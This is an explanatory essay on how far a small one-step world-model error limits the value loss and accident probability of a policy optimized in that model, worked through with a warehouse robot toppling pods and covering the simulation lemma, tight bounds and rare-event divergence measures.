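# Does a Small World-Model Error Bound the Harm an Optimized Policy Can Cause?

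## World models, policies and what counts as a small error

A world model describes how likely each next state of an environment is, given the current state and the action taken. Engineers can write one by hand from the laws of physics, but most recent world models are neural networks trained on recorded experience. They matter most in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act so as to collect reward. Trying out actions in a model takes few resources and doesn't damage anything in the real environment.

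No learned model is exactly right, and people choose an agent's behaviour because it does well in the model. Whether a nearly right model leads to safe behaviour depends on what "nearly right" means and on what has to stay safe. Both have several meanings in the literature, which are easy to confuse.

### A robot in a warehouse

The example in this section is a robot that carries tall shelving units, called pods, between a storage floor and packing stations. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes four learned models that predict how fleets of warehouse robots move, intended for congestion forecasting and routing. *Visual Foresight for Robotic Stow* (2026) describes one that predicts how a storage bin will look after a robot puts an item in it. The example here is far simpler than what either paper models.

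The warehouse's **state** is where the robot is, how fast it is moving and what it is carrying. Each second, the robot takes an **action**, such as speeding up, turning or waiting, and the warehouse moves to a new state. The **transition probabilities** give the chance of each new state, and they depend only on the current state and action. A **policy** is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimized policy is one chosen because it scores highest, or nearly highest, in the world model. This set-up is called a Markov decision process. It assumes that the robot can see the state, but real robots mostly have to infer it from cameras and memory.

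Each action earns a **reward** between 0 and 1. Say the robot earns 1 for every second of work at full speed, less for slower work, and nothing for standing still. The one serious accident that can happen is a pod toppling over. This crushes the stock, or possibly a person, and no later action can undo it. In the mathematics, toppling puts the robot in a state it never leaves, where it earns 0 forever.

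A **discount** factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by 0.99^t. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets 1−γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so in this example it lasts about 100 steps on average. This average length, 1/(1−γ), is the **effective horizon**. For the warehouse robot, it is less than two minutes.

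The **value** of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects. With rewards of at most 1 and an effective horizon of 100, no value can exceed 100.

The last definition is **occupancy**: how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, discounted over time. Summed over all states and actions it also comes to 100 for this robot, although some authors rescale it to 1 so that they can treat it as a probability distribution. Value is then just occupancy times reward:

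V(π) = Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a)

where π is the policy, d its occupancy, r the reward, and the sum runs over all states s and actions a. This shows where a wrong world model does its damage. If the reward function is known, the only thing the model can get wrong is d. The simulated robot ends up in places where the real one wouldn't, or fails to end up where the real one would.

### What people do with the model

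The robot's owners could use their model to plan at run time. At every step, the software simulates many possible futures, scores them, carries out the first action of the best one, checks where the robot has ended up, and plans again. The owners could also train a policy on simulated experience and deploy it without the model. Murphy's example is DreamerV4, whose developers fitted a world model to 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft and then improved a policy entirely inside that model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists similar work on physical machines, including LUMOS, a system that practises skills inside a learned model and transfers them to a real robot without further tuning.

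The remaining use of a world model is to judge a policy before release. Real trials take up hardware and people, and testing whether a robot will do something dangerous can itself be dangerous. So developers run the policy in the model and count successes and failures. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) tests how far these results can be trusted, using seven world models and more than 324,000 simulated runs. It evaluates the models on whether a policy that does better in reality also does better in the model, not just on whether the simulated video looks plausible.

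*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* notes that one learned model can serve both to train a policy and to audit it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Safe World Models* that the value of such an audit depends on how independent the evaluator is of the system it evaluates. If the warehouse model wrongly predicts that a manoeuvre is safe, a policy trained in it may adopt the manoeuvre, and an audit in the same model will pass it.

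### Measuring the error of one step

To call a model's error small, we need a way to measure the distance between two probability distributions. The usual choice is **total variation distance** (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the robot takes a corner with a full pod, and three things can happen.

| | Rounds the corner | Stops short | Topples |
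|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.9500 | 0.0490 | 0.0010 |
| Model | 0.9510 | 0.0485 | 0.0005 |
| Difference | +0.0010 | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |

The largest gap is the 0.001 on "rounds the corner", so the TV is 0.001. This is also half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.002. Many papers report the full sum, known as the L1 distance, so an error of 0.002 in one paper can be the same error as 0.001 in another. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead use the overlap, which is the probability that the two distributions share, here 0.999.

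The model in the table estimates the chance of toppling at half its true value, even though its TV error is only 0.001, which is very good for most purposes. This can happen because TV doesn't weight outcomes by how much they matter.

### Four ways for a model's error to be small

TV compares predictions for a single state and action. A warehouse has an enormous number of state-action pairs, so "the model's error is small" can mean different things depending on how the errors are summarised across them.

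An artificial example shows the differences. Suppose the model is perfect except at one ramp. If the robot takes the ramp at full speed, the pod always topples, but the model predicts that it always rolls down safely. The TV for that state and action is 1, the maximum. The operators who recorded the training data always drove down the ramp slowly.

*Small in every state and action.* The **uniform model error**, written δ, is the largest TV over all states and actions. In the example, a single bad entry makes it 1. If δ were 0.001, the model would have to give toppling on the ramp a probability of at least 0.999. This is the strongest of the four meanings, and a bound on δ covers every policy, but it is also the hardest to establish. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that such a maximum is not easy to achieve or even assess in practice. Assessing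 it requires knowing what happens in every state under every action, including those nobody wants to try.

Error that is *small on average over the training data* is roughly what developers can measure, because it is close to what training minimises. The usual methods adjust the network until its predictions fit the recorded transitions as closely as possible on average, and those transitions come from whatever policy collected the data. In the example, the average error is exactly 0 because the log contains no full-speed descent. A model's predictions for anything absent from its data depend partly on incidental choices its builders made. For the simplest kind of model, a table of counts, Luo and colleagues give a formula that assigns equal probability to every next state if an action has never been tried. Those probabilities fill an empty entry in the table and aren't based on any knowledge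 about ramps.

A model's error can be *small on average over the states that the chosen policy visits*. This average depends on the policy. Suppose a cautious policy takes the ramp slowly, and a fast one takes it at full speed and reaches it every 50 steps. The average error along the cautious policy's path is 0. For the fast policy, the discounted average error is about 0.015 along its path in the model, where the robot keeps returning to the ramp. Along its real path the average is about 0.006, because the pod falls the first time and the robot never returns. Theorists use both versions. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages over the policy's visits in the model, whereas *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) weights the error by visits in the real environment.

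A model's error can be small in the predicted value even when its transitions are wrong, because the mistakes cancel or concern things that earn no reward. Dann and colleagues give the example of an environment with a television showing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static is a poor predictor of what the agent will see but gives every policy its correct value, so the omission is harmless. A model that gives the correct value only for the policies someone checked offers a weaker guarantee. The warehouse model predicts the cautious policy's value perfectly, but that doesn't show it is right about the fast one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) makes the same point about video models that rank robot policies. Their agreement with reality depends on which policies were tested, and may fail for one that visits new states or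 exploits an artifact of the model. The guarantee is weaker still if a model gets only the best achievable value right. Dann and colleagues note that two worlds can have the same best achievable value even though no policy that is nearly optimal in one is nearly optimal in the other.

A small uniform error makes both averages small and bounds the error in value, though this bound grows with the horizon. Small averages or a small error in value do not guarantee a small uniform error.

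### Three things one might want to limit

The cautious and fast policies also illustrate more than one concern. Suppose the cautious policy earns 0.8 per step, for a value of 80 both in the model and in reality. The fast policy earns 1 per step in the model, so its value there is the maximum, 100. In reality, the pod topples on its first trip down the ramp, and the policy's value is about 40.

The **error in a policy's predicted value** is the gap between its value in the model and its value in reality. This error is 0 for the cautious policy and about 60 for the fast one.

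Another is the **loss from choosing the wrong policy**. If these two are the only candidates, an optimizer using the model picks the fast one and gets 40 instead of 80, a loss of 40. Lobel and Parr show that this loss cannot exceed the sum of two value errors, one for the truly best policy and one for the chosen policy. The chosen policy scored at least as well in the model, so if it is worse in reality, the model must have underestimated the better policy, overestimated the chosen one, or both. Here the limit is 0 + 60 = 60, which is above the actual loss of 40.

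The loss can also be small when the value errors are large. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team ran eight versions of a robot policy in a learned video model and compared the results with real trials on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The model ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved, so it would have been useful for picking a policy but not for forecasting its success rate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from reality, however small the difference between them. The cautious and the fast policy are such a pair.

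Both quantities differ from the **probability of a harm event**, a specified bad outcome that either happens or does not happen during a run. Suppose the ramp were safer, and the fast policy toppled a pod in only one run out of a thousand. Its real value would then be about 99.94, well above the cautious policy's 80. Judged by reward, the fast policy would be the right choice, and the model's predicted value of 100 would be almost correct. But the harm probability would still be 0.001 per run, while the model predicts 0. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how many runs there are and who works near the ramp, and the reward function includes neither. Discounting widens the gap between value and harm. A pod that falls after 1,000 steps, about 17 minutes into a run, does as much damage as one that falls at once, but at γ = 0.99 its effect on the value is smaller by a factor of more than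 20,000. It therefore seems wise that Wang and colleagues define a world model to include a safety cost separate from the reward.

### The question

Someone fits a world model and picks a policy that scores highest or nearly highest in it. They may have checked that, in the model, a harm event has some low probability p under that policy. They know that the model's one-step error is at most 0.001 in one of the four senses above, and they deploy the policy. How much larger than p can the real probability of the harm event be over a run of a given length? In which of the four senses must the error be small to put a useful limit on that probability?

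This question is harder than it looks for two reasons. First, a limit on the probability of harm is useful only if it is well below 1, since every probability is at most 1. Second, the optimizer uses the model to choose the policy, so we can't assume that the model's errors are unrelated to the states the policy visits.

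## The simulation lemma: a bound that holds for every policy

Suppose the warehouse model meets the strictest of the four standards: its TV error is at most δ = 0.001 for every action in every state. The **simulation lemma** then limits the error in a policy's predicted value, or **value gap** for short. For rewards between 0 and 1,

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ γδ / (1−γ)²

where V(π) is the real value of policy π and V̂(π) is its value in the model. With γ = 0.99 the right-hand side is 9.9, out of a maximum value of 100. A policy that scores 95 in the model therefore earns at least 85.1 in reality. It doesn't matter which policy it is or how anyone came to choose it.

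### Origin in the study of exploration

In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the lemma as a step towards working out how many actions an agent needs to take in an unfamiliar environment before it can behave nearly optimally. Earlier guarantees for general Markov decision processes held only in the long run, with no bound on how long that would take.

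Kearns and Singh's algorithm counts the outcomes of each action in each state. In a state it has seen too rarely, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action often enough, the state becomes "known". The agent models only the known states and replaces all others with a single state that has no reward and no exit. It then computes two policies in this partial model. One maximizes reward, and the other maximizes the chance of leaving the known states. Kearns and Singh prove that either the first policy achieves close to the best possible reward, or the second has a decent chance of reaching an unknown state. The learning ends because the agent eventually runs out of unknown states to explore.

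The simulation lemma is needed because the agent compares policies it has never carried out, and its estimates have to be right for all of them. The lemma determines how accurate the model must be, and therefore how many tries it takes for a state to count as known.

The agent gets its uniformly accurate model through repeated trials, which in the warehouse would mean sending full pods down the ramp at full speed again and again. With discounted rewards, as Kearns and Singh explain, an agent can't make up for its "youthful mistakes", so they only guarantee a policy that is nearly optimal from the state in which learning stops. If the robot topples its pod while learning, every policy earns 0 from then on, so every policy is optimal and the guarantee holds. That is reasonable in a theory of learning speed, but the guarantee doesn't limit the harm done during learning.

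The 2002 version also measures error differently, requiring every transition probability to be within some α of the truth. The required α shrinks with the square of the number of states. For a toy warehouse with 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a value gap of at most 10 would take an α of about 10⁻¹² or less. Lobel and Parr report that Kakade, Kearns and Langford replaced this requirement in 2003 with a condition on the whole next-state distribution, which is the form used today. Under that condition, a TV of 0.001 is enough to guarantee the same value gap, and in the toy warehouse an α of two in a million would ensure that TV.

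### The proof, step by step

For a fixed policy π, let H(t) be the expected discounted reward of a run in which the model supplies the first t transitions and reality supplies the rest. H(0) is the real value V(π). As t grows, discounting shrinks the rewards that come after the switch to reality, so H(t) approaches the model's value V̂(π). The value gap V̂(π) − V(π) is therefore the sum of all the changes from H(t) to H(t+1).

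Each change is easy to work out. The runs behind H(t) and H(t+1) both follow the model up to time t, and both follow reality from time t+1. They differ in one transition, the one out of the state and action at time t. So

H(t+1) − H(t) = γ^(t+1) · E[ Σ (P̂(s′) − P(s′)) · V(s′) ]

Here P(s′) and P̂(s′) are the real and modelled probabilities that the next state is s′, and V(s′) is the real value of continuing from s′ with the same policy. The sum runs over all next states. The expectation E averages over the states and actions that the policy might reach in the model after t steps.

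Adding these changes over all t gives the exact value gap. Jamieson derives the same identity with a few lines of matrix algebra in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a lecture for a University of Washington course. In this identity, a wrong prediction contributes to the gap only if the policy reaches it in the model and it shifts probability between next states of different value. Refined versions of the lemma therefore weight each error by how often the policy encounters it.

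The rest of the proof replaces each term with its worst case. A TV of at most δ means the model has moved at most δ of probability from some next states to others. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for the robot, so the move changes the expected value by at most δ/(1−γ), or 0.1. The discount weights γ + γ² + γ³ + … add up to γ/(1−γ), or 99. Multiplying this sum by the largest change in expected value gives γδ/(1−γ)², or 9.9.

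The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon because a wrong step can happen at any point in the run and can spoil everything after it. Luo and colleagues point out that errors in a learned reward function have a milder effect. If the predicted reward is off by at most 0.001 at each step, this adds at most 0.001/(1−γ), or 0.1, to the robot's value gap.

The lemma also covers agents with memory, because the argument doesn't require the policy to look only at the current state. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proves a version for policies that use the whole history of the run.

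### Why papers print different constants

Readers comparing formulas across papers can easily be off by a factor of two, or even four. Some of the differences are only notation. Lobel and Parr, and Luo and colleagues, use the L1 distance, which is twice the TV distance, and put a 2 in the denominator to compensate. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) writes V_max for the largest possible value, so one of the two horizon factors does not appear explicitly. All of these formulas give 9.9 for the warehouse robot.

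In other cases the bound really is looser. The proof above used the range of possible values, from 0 to 100. Jamieson multiplies the L1 distance by the largest absolute value, which is the right calculation if values can lie between −100 and 100. This doubles the constant, so his limit for the robot is 19.8. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* has the same doubled constant for rewards between 0 and 1. *CyberWorld* (2026), on learned models for defending computer networks, bounds only the absolute size of values and also doubles the constant. The doubling is justified in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) because its appendix allows rewards from −R_max to R_max.

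### The tight version

All these bounds become too loose to be useful over long horizons. At γ = 0.9999, the formula allows a value gap of 99,990, although no policy can have a value above 10,000. Lobel and Parr trace the problem to the proof, which adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, even after all the probability has been misplaced. They instead track the probability that is still in the right place.

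A real robot and a simulated one start in the same state and follow the same policy. After t steps, each has some probability distribution over possible states. The overlap between the two distributions is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. At the start the overlap is 1.

Both robots follow the same policy, and from any state, whatever the action, the real and modelled next-state distributions overlap by at least 1−δ. So at each step, at least a fraction 1−δ of the probability that the two robots' state distributions share in any state stays shared. Probability that is no longer shared can become shared again later, which only increases the overlap. After t steps the overlap is therefore at least (1−δ)^t.

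With δ = 0.001, this is 0.905 after 100 steps and 0.368 after 1,000. The additive method, which Rajeswaran and colleagues use in their proof, bounds the TV between the two distributions by tδ. That bound reaches 1 after 1,000 steps and 2 after 2,000, although TV cannot exceed 1.

Expected rewards at step t can differ only because of the part that doesn't overlap, and by at most 1 per unit of probability. Adding up the steps gives Lobel and Parr's bound:

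|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ Σ γ^t · (1 − (1−δ)^t) = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ))

To compare the two bounds, let x = γδ/(1−γ), which is roughly the one-step error times the effective horizon. As a share of the maximum value, the linear bound is x and the tight bound is x/(1+x). They are nearly equal when x is small, but as x increases, the linear bound grows without limit while the tight bound approaches 1 without reaching it. The table gives both bounds for a model error of 0.001.

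| γ | Maximum value | Linear bound | Tight bound | Tight bound as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.089 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99,990 | 9,091 | 91% |

The model error is 0.001 in every row, which is negligible if only the next ten steps matter much. But if the next 10,000 matter, a policy with a perfect score in the model might earn only 9% of that score in reality. To keep the value gap below 1% of the maximum, the model error has to be about 0.0001 for an effective horizon of 100, and 0.00001 for a horizon of 1,000.

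Lobel and Parr also treat undiscounted runs of fixed length. With δ = 0.001, the tight bound is 4.8 out of 100 for 100 steps and 368 out of 1,000 for 1,000 steps. These figures are lower than the discounted ones because discounting is equivalent to stopping each run at a random time. Some of those runs last much longer than average, and these long runs contribute most of the possible error.

### The worst case is a small leak

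"Tight" means that no smaller limit could hold for all environments with the same δ. Lobel and Parr prove this with a pair of worlds that reach the limit exactly. Each has two states, a good one that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad one that gives 0 and that the agent can never leave. In one world, an agent that starts in the good state stays there forever, while in the other it moves to the bad state with probability δ at each step.

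The original example puts the leak in the model, but the lemma treats model and reality alike, so we can put the leak in reality instead. The example then describes a warehouse robot that works at full speed and has a one-in-a-thousand chance per second of toppling its pod, a risk the model omits. At γ = 0.99, the robot's value is 100 in the model and 91.0 in reality. At γ = 0.999, it is 1,000 in the model and about 500 in reality.

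Lobel and Parr note that the leak acts like a stronger discount. Earning already stops with probability 1−γ at each step because the run ends, and the leak adds the chance that the pod falls. At γ = 0.999 these two events are equally likely, so the leak roughly halves both the expected time spent earning and the value.

The worst case for this theorem is an ordinary accident that is rare, irreversible and missing from the model. Many other errors do far less damage than the bound allows. If the robot drifts a centimetre off its line and then steers back, for example, the error does almost no damage. But someone who knows only that δ is at most 0.001 can't tell which kind of error their model has.

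### An optimized policy loses at most twice the bound

The lemma also limits the loss from choosing the wrong policy, which, as the previous section explained, is at most the sum of two value gaps. Let π* be the policy with the highest real value, and π̂ the policy with the highest value in the model. In symbols, the loss is

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

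The middle bracket is zero or negative, because π̂ has the highest score in the model. The lemma bounds each of the other two, so the loss is at most twice the bound. For the robot, that is 18.0 out of 100 with the tight version and 19.8 with the linear one. At γ = 0.999, twice the tight bound is 999.5 out of 1,000, so the guarantee rules out almost no possible loss.

Optimizers rarely find the exact best policy. If π̂ falls short of the model's best score by some amount, Rajeswaran and colleagues add that amount to the loss. The argument is general because it requires only a limit on the value gap that covers both policies. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same three bracketed terms with a different limit on the gap.

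The loss from optimizing in the model can be nearly twice the bound. Suppose a robot can take route A, which never topples a pod, or route B, which topples one with probability 0.002 per second. The model gives both routes a probability of 0.001, so its TV error is 0.001 on each. At γ = 0.99 both routes have a value of 91.0 in the model, and if B is even slightly faster, the optimizer picks B. The real values are about 100 for A and 83.5 for B. The model undervalues A by about 9.0 and overvalues B by about 7.5, and these errors add up to a loss of about 16.5.

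### Why optimization cannot break the bound

The bound holds even when an optimizer finds the model's flaws, as optimizers are known to do, because the lemma's premise limits the model's error for every action in every state. Suppose an adversary studies both the model and the real warehouse, then designs the policy that makes the value gap as large as possible. Whatever actions this policy takes, the model's prediction is wrong by at most 0.001 at each step, so the gap can't exceed 9.0.

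The fast policy's value gap of about 60 on the ramp is consistent with this, because δ was 1 in that example and the tight bound is then 99 out of 100.

Ordinary testing gives weaker assurance. If developers pick one policy in advance and test it many times, the average result is a fair estimate of its value. If they test a thousand policies and keep the one with the best average, that average is probably too high, because the selection favors lucky results as well as good policies. Jamieson warns of the same mistake in proofs about learned models. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to be from the true mean. It can't be applied directly to the value of the policy that looks best in the model, because the choice of that policy depends on the same samples. A bound that holds for all policies at once avoids this problem.

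Jamieson calls the amount of data this takes "the cost of uniformity", and we can estimate it with his version of the inequality. If the robot in the toy warehouse with 1,000 states has five actions, about 350 million trials of each action in each state are enough to guarantee a TV of at most 0.001 everywhere with 99% confidence. If we know in advance that each action has only three possible results, about 8 million are enough. Better statistics could lower both figures, but any real warehouse is far more complex than this one.

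Jamieson goes on to show that if the only aim is a nearly optimal policy, the total number of trials can be smaller than this by a factor of about the number of states. A model built from so few trials may have a large TV error, yet the policy that is best in the model is still nearly best in reality. A small δ is therefore sufficient for good optimized behaviour, but not necessary. However, this result relies on independent samples of every action in every state, which make the model's errors random noise. It doesn't carry over to a neural network that is systematically wrong about situations missing from its data. It also limits only the loss in reward, and doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions are accurate for other policies.

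### What the lemma assumes

The simulation lemma is proven, so anyone who argues that a small model error does not limit harm has to reject one of its premises or measure harm by something other than value.

*Uniform error* is the premise that most often fails in practice. Rajeswaran and colleagues think it can also be unnecessary for a model to be accurate everywhere. Their example is a walking robot, whose model needn't be accurate about the different ways the robot might fall and crash. This seems right. Once the pod is on the floor, the warehouse robot earns 0 however the boxes scatter, so the model can be wrong about the boxes without affecting any value. But the model must still be right about which actions bring the pod down, and developers have good reasons not to collect much data on those actions.

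The proof also needs *bounded reward*. It multiplies misplaced probability by the range of possible values, so the limit grows in proportion to the range of rewards. If the designers lower the minimum reward from 0 to −1,000 so that accidents count for more, the limit for the same model becomes about 1,000 times larger. Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 avoids this, but then crushing a worker lowers the reward no more than stopping the robot does.

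The bound also needs discounting or a fixed end to the run to stop errors from accumulating forever. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) studies tasks without either, in which the agent incurs a cost at every step until it reaches a goal. A policy that reaches the goal in the model might never reach it in reality, and its real cost would then be infinite. The lemma for these tasks therefore requires the model's error to be below a threshold that shrinks as the policy's predicted cost grows, so an error that is acceptable for a quick policy can be too large for a slow one.

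Kearns and Singh define a good model as one with the same state space as reality, and assume that the agent can observe the state. Suppose some pods have a loose bolt that the robot's cameras can't see. The model then has one state where reality has two. The real chance of toppling depends on whether the pod's bolt is loose, so a single probability in the model can't match both cases. The history of the run may also matter, since a pod that wobbled on the last corner is more likely to have a loose bolt.

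Finally, the lemma assumes *fixed dynamics*, meaning that the real transition probabilities don't depend on the policy and are the same during deployment as when the error was measured. But floors wear down, wheels lose their grip, and people adapt. If the old policy always stopped for anyone in the aisle, workers may have learned to step out without looking. Under a faster policy they may change their habits again, and a model that was within 0.001 of the warehouse's old dynamics could be much further from the new ones.

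## Rare and severe harms inside a small error

The simulation lemma limits the error in a policy's value, but the warehouse's owners also want to know how likely the robot is to topple a pod. The overlap argument behind the tight version of the lemma can tell them that too. If the model's TV error is at most δ for every action in every state, then for any policy, and for any event that depends only on the first T steps of a run,

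|P̂(event) − P(event)| ≤ 1 − (1−δ)^T

where P(event) is the event's real probability and P̂(event) is its probability in the model. Rewards and discounting don't appear in this bound, so a pod that falls late in the run counts as much as one that falls at the start.

### The bound for a harm event

Lobel and Parr compare the real and simulated robots' states at a single time, but their argument extends to whole runs. While the two runs are identical, we can pair up the random outcomes so that the next states match with probability at least 1−δ. The runs therefore stay identical for all T steps with probability at least (1−δ)^T. In identical runs, either both robots topple a pod or neither does, so only the remaining runs can make the robots' probabilities of toppling a pod differ. The argument also covers events that depend on the history, such as passing the same worker twice without slowing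 down.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved this bound for Markov chains, which is what a decision process becomes once the policy is fixed. They work in formal verification, where engineers use simplified models to calculate, for example, the probability that a system fails within 100 steps. In one example, they simplify a weather model for a resort by dividing humidity into 1,000 bands, and put the resulting one-step error at 0.001. The simplified model gives a probability of 0.3654 for two rainy days in a row within the next three days. The bound guarantees that this is within 0.003 of the exact probability, which is 0.3658.

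That is a useful guarantee for a three-step forecast, but the warehouse robot's runs are much longer.

| Steps | Time | Largest possible gap at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 0.010 |
| 100 | under 2 minutes | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 0.632 |
| 10,000 | under 3 hours | 0.99995 |

So even if the model predicts that a policy never topples a pod, the real probability of toppling one within 17 minutes could be 63%. No better general bound is possible, because the small leak from the previous section reaches this limit exactly, as Bian and Abate show.

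Bian and Abate also express the gap as a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether an observer sees a run from the model or from reality, and the observer must guess which. With δ = 0.001, an observer can be right up to 50.05% of the time after one step, but up to 82% of the time after 1,000 steps.

The bound depends on comparing the probabilities of every possible set of next states. Bian and Abate show how a looser definition of error, which other researchers have used for models that merge similar states, can fail. Suppose the warehouse floor has 1,001 grades of slipperiness. Pods never fall on the least slippery grade and always fall on the most slippery, and the chance of a fall rises by 0.001 from each grade to the next. The looser definition puts all the grades into one group, because each is close to the next, and only compares how often the simulated and real robots enter the group.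 The simulated robot might enter at the safe end and the real one at the dangerous end. The error by this definition is still at most 0.001, but after two steps the probability of a fall is 0 in the model and 1 in reality.

### What an additive limit leaves out

Suppose the owners want to certify that the risk of toppling a pod is at most one in a million per run of 1,000 steps. Even if the model puts the risk at exactly zero, δ has to be about 10⁻⁹. By the previous section's estimate, reaching a TV error of 0.001 takes about 8 million trials of each action in each state if every action has only three possible results. The number of trials grows with the inverse square of the error, so reaching an error of 10⁻⁹ would take about 8 × 10¹⁸. At one trial per second, that is about 250 billion years for each action in each state.

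The requirement is so strict because the limit is additive, so it allows the same absolute error for every event. A shift of 0.001 hardly matters for the 95% chance that the robot rounds a corner, but it can remove an accident with a true probability of 0.001 from the model. Any harm whose one-step probability is below δ can be missing from a model that meets the standard.

The limit on expected losses has the same weakness. Suppose a toppled pod destroys stock worth $2,000. Over 1,000 steps, the real expected loss can exceed the model's prediction by up to 0.632 × $2,000, or about $1,260. If a toppled pod can also start a fire that destroys a $50 million warehouse, the limit rises to about $32 million, although the model's error hasn't changed. If losses have no maximum, the model's error doesn't limit the expected loss. A model with a TV error of 0.001 can omit an outcome of probability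 0.001, and a large enough loss at that probability would exceed any expected loss the owners are prepared to accept.

### Closeness in proportion

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) argue in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that a rise in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%. Both rises are about 0.01, so they count about equally in total variation distance. They point out that people put up with one-in-ten mishaps but keep the probability of most devastating events well below 1%. If a competent person almost never lets something happen, there may be a very good reason.

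A guarantee that takes this into account has to limit the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose that for every state, action and next state, the real probability is at most C times the modelled one. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of all its actions and transitions. The policy is the same in both worlds, so the action probabilities cancel in the ratio, and each of the T transitions contributes a factor of at most C. Every run, and therefore every event, is at most C^T times as likely in reality as in the model:

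P(event) ≤ C^T · P̂(event)

With C = 1.001 and T = 1,000, C^T is about 2.7. If the risk of toppling is one in a million under the model, the real risk is at most 2.7 in a million, whereas a TV error of 0.001 per step would allow a real risk of up to 63%. Over 10,000 steps, C^T grows to about 22,000, which still limits the real risk to 2.2%.

Even this can be too pessimistic if the model's mistake concerns the accident itself. Suppose the model underestimates only toppling, by at most a factor of 2. The real risk is then at most twice the modelled risk, however long the run, because a run contains at most one toppling.

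Ratio bounds are hard to establish, however. They fail if the model gives zero probability to anything that can happen, and checking them for a rare outcome requires observing that outcome many times. Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within 0.1% of its own value takes on the order of a billion trials.

Two other common measures are weaker than a ratio bound but still more sensitive to rare events than TV. They are the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** and the **chi-squared divergence**:

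KL(P‖P̂) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / P̂(x))

χ²(P‖P̂) = Σ (P(x) − P̂(x))² / P̂(x)

where the sums run over all possible outcomes x. To get a limit for a single event, we can sort all outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't", which never increases either divergence. If p is the event's real probability and p̂ its probability in the model, this gives

p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p̂)

p ≤ p̂ + √(χ² · p̂(1−p̂))

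As p̂ shrinks, the chi-squared limit shrinks with the square root of p̂, while the KL limit shrinks only logarithmically. The table compares the four measures when each equals 0.1 over the whole run (for the ratio, this means C^T = 1.1). For all four, a one-step value of 0.001 grows to about 0.1 over 100 steps. The KL row uses a numerical solution of the two-outcome case, which gives a tighter limit than the simple formula.

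| Measure for the whole run | Event at 1% in the model | Event at one in a million | Event at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV of 0.1 | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| KL of 0.1 | 8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| χ² of 0.1 | 4.1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| Ratio of 1.1 | 1.1% | 1.1 in a million | 1.1 in a billion |

The entries are the largest real probabilities that each measure allows. KL gives a tighter limit than TV for rare events, but a disaster that the model rates at one in a billion could still have a real probability of 0.7%.

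The measures can also give very different values for the same model. Suppose a model assigns toppling a probability of one in a billion per step when the true probability is one in a thousand. Its TV error is 0.001 and its KL divergence is about 0.013, which both look small. But its chi-squared divergence is about 1,000, and the ratio of the true probability of toppling to the model's is a million.

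KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If the model P̂ omits an accident that has probability 0.001 under the real distribution P, KL(P‖P̂) is infinite, but KL(P̂‖P) is about 0.001. The distribution that will generate the real events must come first for the measure to catch omitted harms.

### How much a clean record proves

Developers can also ignore the model's probabilities and test the policy in reality. If an accident has probability p per trial, the probability of no accidents in n independent trials is (1−p)^n. This falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because ln 20 is about 3. After n accident-free trials, 3/n is therefore a 95% upper limit on the accident's probability. This is called the **rule of three**. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives the exact limits as 13.9% after 20 accident-free trials and 5.8% after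 50. Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that a drug may still cause a side effect that didn't appear in the trial.

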